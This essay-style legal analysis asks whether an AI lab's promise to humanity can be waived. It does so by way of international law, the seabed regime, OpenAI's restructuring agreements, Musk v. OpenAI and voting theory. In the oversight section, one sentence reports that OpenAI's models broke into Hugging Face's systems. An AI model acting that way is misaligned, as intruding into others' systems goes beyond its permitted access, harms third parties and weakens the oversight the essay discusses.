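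An *erga omnes* duty can be like a lift that Ann has promised separately to Ben, his brother and his sister. She is completely free only if all three release her. A peremptory norm is more like the law on the roofer's safety harness, which she cannot sign away. In Hohfeld's terms, *erga omnes* describes who holds the claims, and "peremptory" means that the holders have no power to waive them. So a lab's critics who want a duty that nobody can waive should want it to be peremptory. A duty that is only *erga omnes* can be waived, but only if everyone agrees.

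In its *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022), the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who work for the United Nations, set out how lawyers can identify peremptory norms. Orakhelashvili writes in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC* that most of the 23 conclusions obviously restate earlier work. Under the conclusions, every peremptory norm gives rise to obligations *erga omnes*, but the Commission didn't claim that every obligation *erga omnes* arises from a peremptory norm. Its non-exhaustive list of examples covers aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, the basic rules of humanitarian law, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, torture and the right of self-determination.

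A later norm of the same character can modify or even end a peremptory norm. The Commission thought that a very large and representative majority of states, but not every state, must accept a norm as peremptory. Such a majority may therefore be able to end a norm that no state could end alone, though it is hard to imagine states bringing back slavery this way. The people whom the norm protects would have no formal say, because only the acceptance of states counts.

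Ramcharan, in *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns*, complained that the conclusions had little to do with threats such as climate change, and he called for "instant" peremptory norms to deal with them. The Court's climate opinion of July 2025 didn't call states' duties to protect the climate peremptory. The judges did unanimously find that states owe those duties *erga omnes*, in particular the duty to prevent significant harm across borders, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains.

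According to Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*, a state that hasn't been injured can demand that a polluting state stop and guarantee not to do it again, but it can't claim reparations for itself. So if a large polluter paid a few island states not to complain, other states could still demand that it cut its emissions. If all the world's governments agreed to laxer rules, probably no state would be left to complain, but Dana would still have to live with the result.

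| Kind of duty | Example | Who can complain of a breach? | Can one state give up the duty? | Can all states together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owed to one state | Keeping a mountain road open for Spain | Spain | Yes, if it is Spain | Spain's agreement is enough |
| Owed to all states but not peremptory | Preventing serious harm to the climate | Every state | Only as far as that state is concerned | Yes, by agreeing on another rule |
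| Peremptory | Not committing genocide | Every state | No | Only by recognising a new norm of the same rank |

### What an injured state can waive

The Commission's most detailed rules on waiver are in the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles aren't a treaty, but courts often rely on them. The General Assembly's resolution merely "takes note" of them and commends them to governments (quoted in Tams 2002).

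The articles treat permission beforehand and forgiveness afterwards separately. Under Article 20, an act that would otherwise wrong a state does not wrong it if the state validly consented and the act stays within the limits of that consent. Under Article 45, an injured state loses the right to complain if it has validly waived its claim, or if its conduct amounts to accepting that the claim has lapsed.

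The International Law Commission's commentary (2007) distinguishes consenting to a particular act from ending the duty that the act would otherwise breach. If a state lets a foreign air force fly over its territory on Tuesday, the air force still needs permission for Wednesday. Similarly, Ben can excuse Ann from driving his mother this week and still hold her to her promise for next week.

The Commission was also strict about what counts as consent. A state must actually express it, and it isn't enough that the state would have agreed if asked. For the same reason, Ben's brother couldn't release Ann. The official who consents needs the authority to do so, and consent obtained by coercion or fraud may be invalid. Germany annexed Austria in 1938, and the Nuremberg tribunal later found that Austria hadn't agreed, and that any agreement would have been coerced and so no excuse.

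Excuses work differently from consent. Hungary stopped work on a dam project it had agreed to build with its neighbour, arguing that environmental dangers had made stopping necessary. The Court answered, in a passage the Commission quotes, that necessity can excuse a state for not performing a treaty but doesn't end the treaty. The duty revives once the emergency is over, as Ann's does after the road accident.

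The harder cases involve duties that a state owes to everyone. Suppose a large state invades a smaller neighbour and bombs some of a third country's ships. Two years later, the neighbour signs a peace treaty and gives up its claim to compensation.

1. The neighbour has waived its own claim under Article 45, if nobody forced it to sign.
2. The third country can still claim for its ships, because under Article 46 each injured state can complain separately.
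3. Every other state can still demand that the invader stop and promise not to do it again. Article 48 allows this when a state owes the duty to the international community as a whole.
4. The neighbour couldn't have made the invasion lawful by consenting in advance. Under Article 26, consent is no excuse for breaching a peremptory norm.

Foreign troops are not invaders if the state has invited them in. Likewise, Ann breaks no promise if Ben's mother refuses to get into the car.

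It is less clear whether other states could insist on compensation that the neighbour had agreed to give up. Article 48 lets them demand reparation in the interest of the injured state or of the duty's beneficiaries, who might include ordinary people. The Commission thought that even an injured state's consent shouldn't prevent others from pressing for a settlement that complies with international law. But a small country that badly wants peace might reasonably object to distant governments holding out for a better deal.

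On this model, an official who speaks for one community can waive what a promisor owes that community, but not what it owes everyone else. If Rob Bonta settled OpenAI's obligations to California's attorney general, the governments of France and Kenya would keep any right to complain they already had. A company's promise probably doesn't give them such a right in international law, however.

### The seabed that belongs to mankind

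The claims described so far all belong to states, but in one case a treaty gives rights to mankind itself. Large areas of the deep ocean floor are strewn with lumps of rock that contain manganese, cobalt and other metals and take millions of years to form. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the seabed beyond national borders as the common heritage of mankind, partly because he feared that rich countries would otherwise divide it among themselves.

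The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention adopted the idea for this part of the seabed, which it calls the Area. The rules are in the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*. Article 136 makes the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Article 137 bars every state, person and company from appropriating any of it, and provides that all rights in the resources are "vested in mankind as a whole". The International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Under Article 140, it must share the financial benefits fairly, with particular regard to the needs of developing states.

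This looks like a promise to humankind as one body, with a guardian to speak for it. A will theorist might say that the rights belong to the Authority, but its control over them is limited, because under Article 137 the resources "are not subject to alienation". The Authority can license mining and object to unlicensed mining, but it can't give the seabed away. It therefore has the power to enforce humankind's claim but not to surrender it, which is an appropriate limit on a representative of people who can't consent.

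The ban on alienation is weaker than it sounds, since it covers the minerals only while they are still on the seabed. A company that collects them under the Authority's rules can own and sell them. This would be sensible for something that grows back, like apples in an orchard, but these minerals take millions of years to form. If the Authority licensed enough mining, mankind would still own the deposit but there would be nothing left in it, and Dana would have much the same complaint as if somebody had sold it.

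The drafters also tried to stop later governments from abandoning the common heritage principle. In Article 311(6) of the convention, the parties agree never to amend the basic principle in Article 136 and never to join an agreement that derogates from it. The wording resembles the definition of a peremptory norm, but the article binds only the states that joined the convention, and the Commission's 2022 list of such norms doesn't include the principle.

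The parties to a treaty can ordinarily end it if they all agree, so the parties to the convention might one day replace it with a treaty that divides the seabed among them. If the rights belong to mankind, however, the parties would be like Ben and Ann trying to cancel the lift after Ben's mother's right had become fixed. Mankind could object only through the Authority, which the same governments run.

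### How the 1994 agreement changed the deal

The convention's original mining rules were generous to poorer countries, and most industrial states refused to accept them. Shortly before the convention came into force, governments negotiated a second agreement, which the General Assembly adopted on 28 July 1994, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Law of the Sea* (2022). No state voted against it. The 1994 agreement prevails where it conflicts with the convention's mining rules.

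The original rules would have required mining companies to make their technology available on fair terms to the Enterprise, a mining business that the Authority would run for mankind. Under the new agreement, the Enterprise has to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and governments no longer have to pay for its first mine. The agreement dropped limits on how much metal companies could produce from the seabed, which were meant to protect countries that mine the same metals on land. It also dropped a conference that could have rewritten the system 15 years after commercial mining began, and it let groups of states on the Authority's council, such as the largest consumers of the metals, block decisions.

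Nobody amended Article 136, and the 1994 agreement reaffirms it. The seabed was still the common heritage of mankind, but mankind's representative now had fewer ways to benefit from it. This resembles a promisor reinterpreting a promise, except that mostly the same governments made the promise and spoke for its beneficiaries.

The agreement's defenders reasonably reply that a right to royalties is worth nothing if every country that can afford to mine stays outside the system, and that the changes persuaded most industrial states to join. An English judge who had to consent on Dana's behalf might well have approved the exchange if the alternative was an unregulated race for the seabed. But the negotiators didn't need a judge's approval. They also failed to persuade the United States, which signed the 1994 agreement but never joined the convention.

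### American licences

A US law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, lets the government license American citizens and companies to mine the seabed beyond national borders. Congress meant it to apply only until negotiations on the convention finished. The government holds that mining there is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and so doesn't need the Authority's permission.

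In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up the permits. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that on 21 January 2026 the agency in charge, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The next day, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, up from an earlier request for 25,000. That area partly overlaps zones that two of its sister companies are exploring under contracts with the Authority. So the same corporate group is working with the Authority, which represents mankind, while asking the United States for permission to bypass it.

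No commercial permit exists yet. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reported that NOAA certified a separate application in May to explore another 122,000 square kilometres. The agency must still finish an environmental review before it can issue that licence. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported in November that the company expected a decision on the combined application by mid-December. That decision covers only certification, which comes before the environmental review, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). Van Dyke, who supports the industry, reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* that an official promised to issue the first mining permit within 12 months.

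Whether the United States may do this is disputed. It never accepted Article 137, but Legal 500 reports the argument that the Authority's exclusive control over the seabed is now part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty. If the duty to respect mankind's rights is also *erga omnes*, any state could demand that the United States stop. The Authority, which represents mankind, has not been very forceful so far. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) describes its inquiry into whether contractors, including the two sister companies, had broken their contracts. In July, however, the Authority extended the exploration contract of one of them, Nauru Ocean Resources, according to Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace*, a Czech report of the campaign group's objections.

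Also in July, the Authority's members were due to consider asking an international tribunal about mining by states outside the convention, according to *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They seem not to have made the request. blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that the session ended without agreement on mining rules. The environmental group WWF complained that, apart from the budget, the only significant decision was to let mining companies attend as provisional observers. More than 45 countries want a moratorium on mining.

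If one state behaved like this towards another, Article 45 would raise the question of whether it had acquiesced in losing its claim. The Authority would argue that it can't acquiesce in losing something it has no power to give away. That argument would protect mankind's legal position but wouldn't physically protect the rocks.

The public has had to use other arguments. In September two conservation groups sued NOAA over the exploration certificate, as the Center for Biological Diversity announced in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). They argue that the agency didn't publish documents required by American law, not that the seabed belongs to mankind. The 1980 Act lets people sue if the mining may harm a valid legal interest of theirs. The convention gives Clara no comparable right, even though she is one of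 the people it is meant to benefit.

### A seabed authority for AI

If governments set up a similar body for AI, it could speak for humankind. But it might not, because governments would appoint its members and some of those governments would want the labs' business. It would therefore help to let ordinary people bring cases too.

A treaty wouldn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic directly, because only states and some international organisations can be parties to one. Article 137 mentions companies, but it applies to them through their governments. Under Article 139, each party must ensure that companies with its nationality, or under the effective control of its nationals, follow the rules. Canada is a party, so it arguably has a duty to restrain The Metals Company's American subsidiary. Other parties must also refuse to recognise rights to minerals taken in breach of the convention. This could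 cause difficulties for a company that, according to PJ Media, is considering processing plants overseas.

Both AI labs are American companies, so an AI treaty without the United States would have to rely on this kind of indirect pressure. Other countries could ban sales by a lab that had abandoned its mission, but this would help only while the lab needed those countries more than they needed the lab. If the United States did join, a lab could try to move its most valuable work to a subsidiary in a country that hadn't.

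The American government may have duties of its own, whatever the labs promised. If the duty to prevent serious harm across borders covers AI as well as emissions, the United States would owe other states reasonable care to keep its companies from causing a catastrophe. Neither a lab's board nor California's attorney general could waive that duty, because it would be owed to other countries. It would require much less than benefiting all of humanity, but it would remain in force if a lab dropped its mission.

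Even if a mission were unamendable, governments could still change how much people receive under it. Suppose a treaty gives mankind a right to share in the benefits of AGI and forbids any amendment to that principle. Under the original rules, a lab with revenue of $100 billion a year must pay 10% of it into a fund for everyone and let poorer countries run its models at cost. Ten years later, a new implementing agreement lowers the payment to 2% and drops the access rule. Mankind still has its right to a share, but Clara's part of the money falls from $1.22 a year to 24 cents, and she can no longer use the models cheaply.

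Making the percentage and the access rule unamendable too might solve this for a single lab that has already promised them. It could backfire in a treaty, since governments are less likely to join if they can never adjust the terms. If the drafters of 1982 had made the production limits and the technology rules unamendable along with the principle, most industrial states would probably have stayed out, and the Authority would have had even less influence over who mines the seabed.

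## Attorneys general, courts and regulators as releasers

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, claims to speak for humankind about AI, though no international body does. She represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state, and according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". If she can enforce OpenAI's mission on humanity's behalf, perhaps she can also release the company from it.

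### Why beneficiaries don't enforce a charity's duties

Suppose a widow leaves $2 million to feed hungry people in Oakland, and the trustees spend it on a yacht. Thousands of people might have eaten the meals, but none of them had a right to any particular meal, and nobody knows who will be hungry next year. If all of them could sue, they might ask for different things, and the charity would spend its money on lawyers. So the law gives the attorney general the job of suing the trustees.

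Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, according to a federal judge's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026). The state supreme court then let trustees sue too, partly because relying on one official had proved impractical, but it still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public. Later decisions also let donors sue, including one who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA and complained that the university hadn't hired a qualified person.

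An attorney general is a little like a debt collector. If Ann owes Ben $100, his collector can pursue her or decide that it isn't worth the trouble, but he can't cancel the debt unless Ben authorized him to. Some collectors are authorized to settle for $80, and an attorney general can similarly let the Oakland trustees repay $1.8 million because a trial would cost more than the rest of what they owe. That settlement forgives part of a past wrong, but it doesn't allow the trustees to buy another yacht next year.

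Trustees can sue each other over a breach, which is another reason to think that a power to enforce doesn't include a power to release. If it did, two trustees of a food charity who no longer wanted to feed people could release each other from that duty.

### What the officials gave up and what they kept

Jennings began her review in October 2024, two months before OpenAI announced its original restructuring plan, and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the finances. After OpenAI revised the plan, Rob Bonta's office signed its memorandum for California on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" the next day.

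Both officials dropped their objections to the restructuring in return for concessions, of which Not For Private Gain counts 20. The most important is probably that the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can also halt the release of a model. Bonta's office must receive 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to change the company's mission, but he would have to go to court to stop the change.

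Not For Private Gain also compares the new structure with the one OpenAI had from 2019:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Who controls the business? | The nonprofit, which managed it | The company's own board, whose members the nonprofit appoints |
| Who gets profits above a cap? | The nonprofit | Shareholders, including the nonprofit, because the cap has gone |
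| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No, apart from its powers over safety and the board |
| What can the attorneys general supervise? | The nonprofit, and through it the whole business | The nonprofit's remaining powers and OpenAI's compliance with the agreements |

The public's loss is easiest to measure in profits. Under the old structure, investors' profits were capped at a level "north of $250 billion", according to the court order on FindLaw, and the rest would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit now has about 26% of the shares instead. Assuming a cap of exactly $250 billion and ignoring the small stake it already had, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion of a $300 billion total payout under the old rule and would receive $78 billion under the new one. Of a $1 trillion payout, it would have received $750 billion and would now receive $260 billion. The nonprofit does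 worse under the new rule if the total payout exceeds about $338 billion.

This leaves out a warrant that gives the nonprofit more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't published how many shares the nonprofit would get, or the details of the final caps. Bonta relied on OpenAI's statement that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. That may well be true on average, but the nonprofit gave up the most in the case where AGI makes OpenAI enormously rich, which is when Clara would most need a share. That loss is the closest the restructuring came to a release, although the nonprofit gave up the money and the officials only declined to object.

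### Release, settlement or a decision not to sue

News outlets and the Delaware governor's office described the officials' decision in different ways. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes OpenAI as "settling an investigation". The governor's office also called the decision a settlement, in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025). Macau Daily Times' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* says in one paragraph that Jennings "approved the plan" and in another that she "did not object" to it.

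One way to tell these apart is to imagine that Bonta's successor takes office in 2031 and believes that OpenAI has abandoned its mission:

- If Bonta only decided not to sue, she can sue over anything, including the 2025 restructuring.
- If he settled, she can't reopen what the settlement covers, but she can sue over everything else.
- If he released OpenAI from the mission, she has nothing to enforce.

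California's memorandum fits the second description because Bonta agreed not to object, provided that nothing important changed and the nonprofit's board approved the deal. The agreement covers only that transaction, and both sides reserved their rights in any other. Bonta also had OpenAI agree that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the mission and to its "public beneficiaries", which would be a strange thing to include in a release.

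Delaware's document is a statement from Jennings, so it looks more like a conditional decision not to sue. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, both officials said they would not object as long as OpenAI met the conditions, and reserved the right to go to court.

OpenAI's critics don't think the officials released it either. Marc Toberoff, Elon Musk's lawyer, told Bloomberg Law (*Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025) that attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, later provided some evidence when he testified that the committee had twice formally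 asked for a model to be delayed.

Kolter's testimony comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), which otherwise raises concerns about oversight of OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and the group couldn't find out whether Kolter's committee was involved in the decisions that led to this. It also found no sign that the committee has its own staff. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, but hadn't done so by September. On this reading, OpenAI still has its duty, but the people who should enforce it are too weak.

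OpenAI thinks it never left its mission. Five months before the agreements, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it told Bonta that its critics had "serious misconceptions" about its commitment to its founding principles. Since the restructuring, it has described the nonprofit as the largest long-term beneficiary of its success. These positions make it hard for OpenAI to also argue that the officials released it from its mission.

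The distinction between a settlement and a release seems to make little practical difference to the 2025 restructuring itself. The public can't sue and the officials have promised not to, so OpenAI can treat the restructuring as finished. But the distinction does matter for what OpenAI does next. If its safety committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons in 2031, Bonta's successor could go to court, and OpenAI couldn't defend itself with the memorandum.

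### Forty million people and 8.2 billion

California has about 39 million people and Delaware about one million, together roughly 0.5% of the 8.2 billion people alive. The other 99.5% had no vote in the elections of the two states' attorneys general, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings.

If the lab made its promise to each person, 8.16 billion people would still hold claims even if each official could release the lab on behalf of everyone in their state. If humankind instead holds one claim as a single body, the two officials represent only one in 205 of its members, which is too few to act for humankind.

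States often act for outsiders. If a charity in Sacramento runs clinics in Malawi, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises it, though none of the patients can vote for him. The patients are probably better off for that supervision, but they would object if he let the charity close the clinics and build a museum in Sacramento. The example shows that an official may protect outsiders without their permission, not that he may give up their claims.

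Bankruptcy better supports the view that officials can release a company from what it owes to foreigners. When an American company goes bankrupt, a judge can cancel most of what it owes to a supplier in Vietnam, who had no say in choosing the judge. But the supplier chose to do business with the company, receives notice, can file a claim, and normally gets the same share as similar American creditors. Clara, by contrast, received no notice, and OpenAI isn't bankrupt.

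The officials also did not treat Californians and foreigners equally. The first commitment in Bonta's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, which does nothing for Clara, and the introduction mentions jobs and tax revenue. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) welcomed a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests". Americans elect these officials, so this is to be expected. But if a guardian negotiated a child's claim and got a job for his own son as part of the deal, a court would examine the deal closely.

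It would also be odd if the power to release depended on where a company chose to incorporate. OpenAI's founders could have picked Nevada instead of Delaware. If Jennings could release OpenAI from a promise to the world, the founders would have chosen their own releaser, whereas Ann can't choose which of Ben's relatives may release her. A lab seeking an easy release could also look for the state with the most obliging attorney general.

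### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, claiming among other things that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by turning itself into a profit-making business.

Musk first asked the court to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because it was a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* argues that this part of the ruling was not mainly about standing, the right to bring a case, although some commentators thought Musk had lost on this claim because he lacked it. The judge's "toss-up" remark supports that argument, since it was about whether the trust existed. She also said that using the public's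 money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit would cause "significant and irreparable harm", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025), and she offered an early trial.

Musk also asked Bonta's office for permission to sue in the attorney general's name. It refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), so he had to rely on his own standing as a donor. OpenAI argued that donors can't enforce a charitable trust, and also that Musk had given much of his money through intermediary funds. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk could sue as the person who set up the alleged trust, and she rejected OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial.

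The jury was advisory, so the judge would make the final decision (Fortune, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off dates were in August and November 2021, according to ForkLog's *Musk Loses Legal Battle Against Sam Altman and OpenAI*. The jurors had to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form if they found the claims late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a trust. The judge adopted their verdict.

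Musk said he would appeal, but he ordinarily can't until the judge has decided the whole case, which still includes competition claims. On 19 May he asked her for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By August she hadn't granted it and he hadn't filed an appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). A mediator has been trying to settle the whole dispute. In late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

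If the mediation succeeds, Musk might drop his own claims in return for money or a change in how OpenAI runs itself. It would be absurd if that also ended what OpenAI owes Clara, whom he has never met.

### Why a late lawsuit doesn't end the duty

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and insisted that the only question was when Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had stolen a charity. The jury didn't find that they had stolen anything, that they were innocent, or that anyone had released OpenAI from its mission.

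Courts limit how long people have to sue because witnesses forget things and people need to know when old disputes are over. These reasons don't concern whether the defendant still owes something. As with the debt that Ben was too late to sue over, OpenAI still owes whatever it owed before the verdict.

Time limits also apply to each breach separately. If OpenAI's nonprofit sold its shares in 2030 and spent the money on bonuses, the 2026 verdict about events before 2021 wouldn't protect it. The verdict doesn't bind the attorneys general, because they weren't parties to the case.

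OpenAI's other main defence was that Musk's donations came without conditions. If the court had accepted this defence, it would have been finding that his gifts never created a special duty, not releasing OpenAI from one.

### Whether a law or a safety approval could release a lab

An official who approves an AI model permits the lab to release it, but does not address what the lab has promised. The approval is much like Ann's driving licence and her car's safety inspection, which allow her to drive but don't settle whether she should drive Ben's mother on Tuesday.

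In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice under its AI Act, which both cover the safety of advanced models. OpenAI risks penalties in California if it doesn't follow the framework. Not For Private Gain compares the framework with OpenAI's older and stricter set of safety commitments, the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of dangerous ability, and it covers models used only inside the company. The new framework doesn't require OpenAI to stop, and it mostly covers models released to outsiders.

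Suppose OpenAI trains a model with critical abilities and keeps developing it inside the company. It might satisfy the new framework, and so the Californian and European rules the framework was written for, while breaking its commitment in the older Preparedness Framework. Neither government would have released OpenAI from that commitment, because neither was deciding what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI can fairly reply that the Preparedness Framework is still in force, and that it paused some work on its Astra model when the model came close to the critical level. That also supports the view that the law did not release OpenAI, since a company that thought the law had replaced its promises would have had no reason to keep the older document.

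Bonta and Jennings also did not consider the duty fulfilled once a model passed a safety test. Under both agreements, the nonprofit's committee can halt a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow its release.

A legislature could go further and pass a law stating that no AI company owes humanity anything. Courts in that state or country would then have to dismiss cases like Musk's. The law would end the legal duty there, but it is hard to see how it could end a moral one. Clara, who had no part in electing the legislature, could still say that OpenAI had made a promise.

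A law can also make it impossible to keep a promise. If Congress banned American labs from selling AGI abroad, OpenAI wouldn't wrong Clara by obeying. The ban would excuse OpenAI only while it lasted, and wouldn't release it from the promise. In the meantime, OpenAI could still send money to people in her position. Its excuse would be much weaker if it had lobbied for the ban, just as Ann's would be if she had asked the police to close the road.

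## A public vote as a release

If no official can release a lab on humanity's behalf, the lab could try asking humanity. Fortune (2023) reported that Sam Altman's "dream scenario" for governing AI was a deliberation involving every human being. A lab that wanted to drop its mission might hold a worldwide referendum, go to a world assembly, or ask a few hundred randomly chosen people.

### What a majority can give up

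Suppose Ann has promised Ben that she will drive his mother to hospital on Tuesday, but Ann's husband wants the car that day. Ann, her husband and Ben's brother vote to release her from the promise, and Ben votes against. Ann still owes Ben the lift, because he is the one she promised. On the distributive reading, everyone alive is in Ben's position. A referendum on releasing the lab would then be billions of separate decisions, and a majority for release wouldn't bind anyone who voted no.

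So the lab would need everybody to agree. Suppose each of the 8.2 billion people has only a one in a million chance of refusing. The lab should still expect about 8,200 refusals. If people decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is less than 1 in 10^3,500, and for the lab to have an even chance of unanimity, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 12 billion.

An ordinary majority would leave the lab much further from being released. Suppose everyone alive has a vote, 60% of them use it, and 51% of those vote yes. Then 2.5 billion people, about 31% of humanity, have agreed, 2.4 billion have refused, and 3.3 billion haven't answered. At that turnout, 83% of voters would have to say yes for half of humanity to have agreed.

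These figures include babies as voters. If 2.4 billion people are under 18 and only adults can vote, the same result means that 1.8 billion people, or 22% of those alive today, agreed to release the lab. Even if every adult who turned out voted yes, only 42% of people alive today would have agreed, and the unborn can't vote.

Each yes vote could still validly release the lab from its promise to the person who cast it. But in a secret ballot, the lab wouldn't know who had released it. That matters if it promised people money, because it would still have to pay everyone else. It hardly matters for safety, which the lab can't withhold from only some people.

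### Locke's argument for majority rule

On the collective reading there is only one claim, so the lab needs only one release. But a vote can give that release only if it counts as humankind's own act. A football club's members can cancel their lift by a vote of seven to five because the club's rules make a majority's decision the club's decision. The twelve people at the bus stop have no such rule, so if seven of them tell the driver not to come back, they haven't spoken for the other five.

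In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke explained where such a rule could come from. He thought that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under political power without consenting to it. When some of them agree to form a community, they become one body, which can move only one way at a time and so has to go where the greater part carries it. Requiring unanimity would soon break the community up, since some members are always ill or busy and others disagree.

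For Locke, a majority gets its authority from an earlier agreement that each member made, and humankind has never made one. Locke also says that people may form a community without anyone else's permission because doing so leaves outsiders as free as they were. If five billion people formed a community and voted to release a lab, Clara, who hadn't joined, would keep any claim she had. On the collective reading, the five billion wouldn't be humankind, so they couldn't give up its claim.

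A lab could argue that people accept the result of a vote by taking part in it. But someone who votes no may only be trying to stop the release, as Ben was when he went to the meeting.

Supply Side Liberal's *John Locke's Argument for Majority Rule* also points out that Locke mainly argues for some procedure that binds all of a society's members, since a society without one is no better than no society at all. That argument doesn't single out majority rule, which is just what people tend to fall back on when they regard each other as equals. The need for a procedure is also weaker when the question is whether humanity can release a lab, because without one the lab just has to keep its word, whereas a country that can't make binding decisions has no laws.

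People would therefore have to choose a voting rule, such as a simple majority, two thirds, or a majority in every country, before they voted on the release. They would also need a way to choose among these rules.

States already accept majority votes among themselves, because they agree to the United Nations' voting rules when they join. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a panel on AI, for a term that began in February 2026. The two states that lost can't object that the vote doesn't bind them. But Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's, so a majority of states may not represent a majority of people.

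### Whether everyone with a stake should have a say

Some democratic theorists don't think voters need to belong to an organised group already. On the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. One chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) traces this principle to a line in Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". The line originally concerned a child with several guardians, who all had to agree to anything that would end the guardianship. Taken literally, it requires unanimity before anyone ends a duty of care. The modern principle requires only that people have a say, so they can still be outvoted.

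In the same volume, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that limiting the vote to people who live near each other made sense when your neighbours' actions mattered most to you. Governments and companies now affect people thousands of miles away, so he proposes a higher tier of government in which everyone affected can vote on what concerns them all. Clara, who has no vote in California, would have one in that tier.

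However, Goodin's principle determines only who should vote on matters that people ought to decide by voting. He adds that some things "should not be decided by a vote", and mentions individual rights as one common way to identify them. A promisee's claim is a right, so even a referendum that included everyone might be the wrong way to end it.

Having a stake is also different from holding a claim. Ann and her husband both had a stake in whether she drove on Tuesday, so the all-affected principle would give them both a vote on her promise. It would also give votes to OpenAI's employees and shareholders, who might gain a good deal if the company dropped its mission.

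*Defining the demos* (2012) criticises the principle on different grounds, arguing that democracy is about people acting, so only agents can have a vote, and not everyone with interests is an agent. It recommends asking what a group may permissibly do, rather than who gets to decide. For a lab, that means asking whether it may drop its mission at the expense of the people who refuse to release it, and adding more voters doesn't answer that question.

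Equal votes cause trouble too. Goodin defends "one person one vote" because representatives decide many different matters, so someone with little at stake in one has a lot at stake in another. A single referendum on a lab's mission decides only one matter, so these differences don't even out. Suppose the vote is on the policy that makes 8.1 billion people $1,000 richer and 100 million people $20,000 poorer. If everyone votes for their own financial interest, the losers are outnumbered 81 to one.

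Some theorists would give people more votes when they have more at stake. Each loser stands to lose 20 times what a winner gains, so each loser would get 20 votes. The losers would then cast 2 billion votes against 8.1 billion and still be outvoted. Goodin also warns that people will exaggerate if asked how much they have at stake.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

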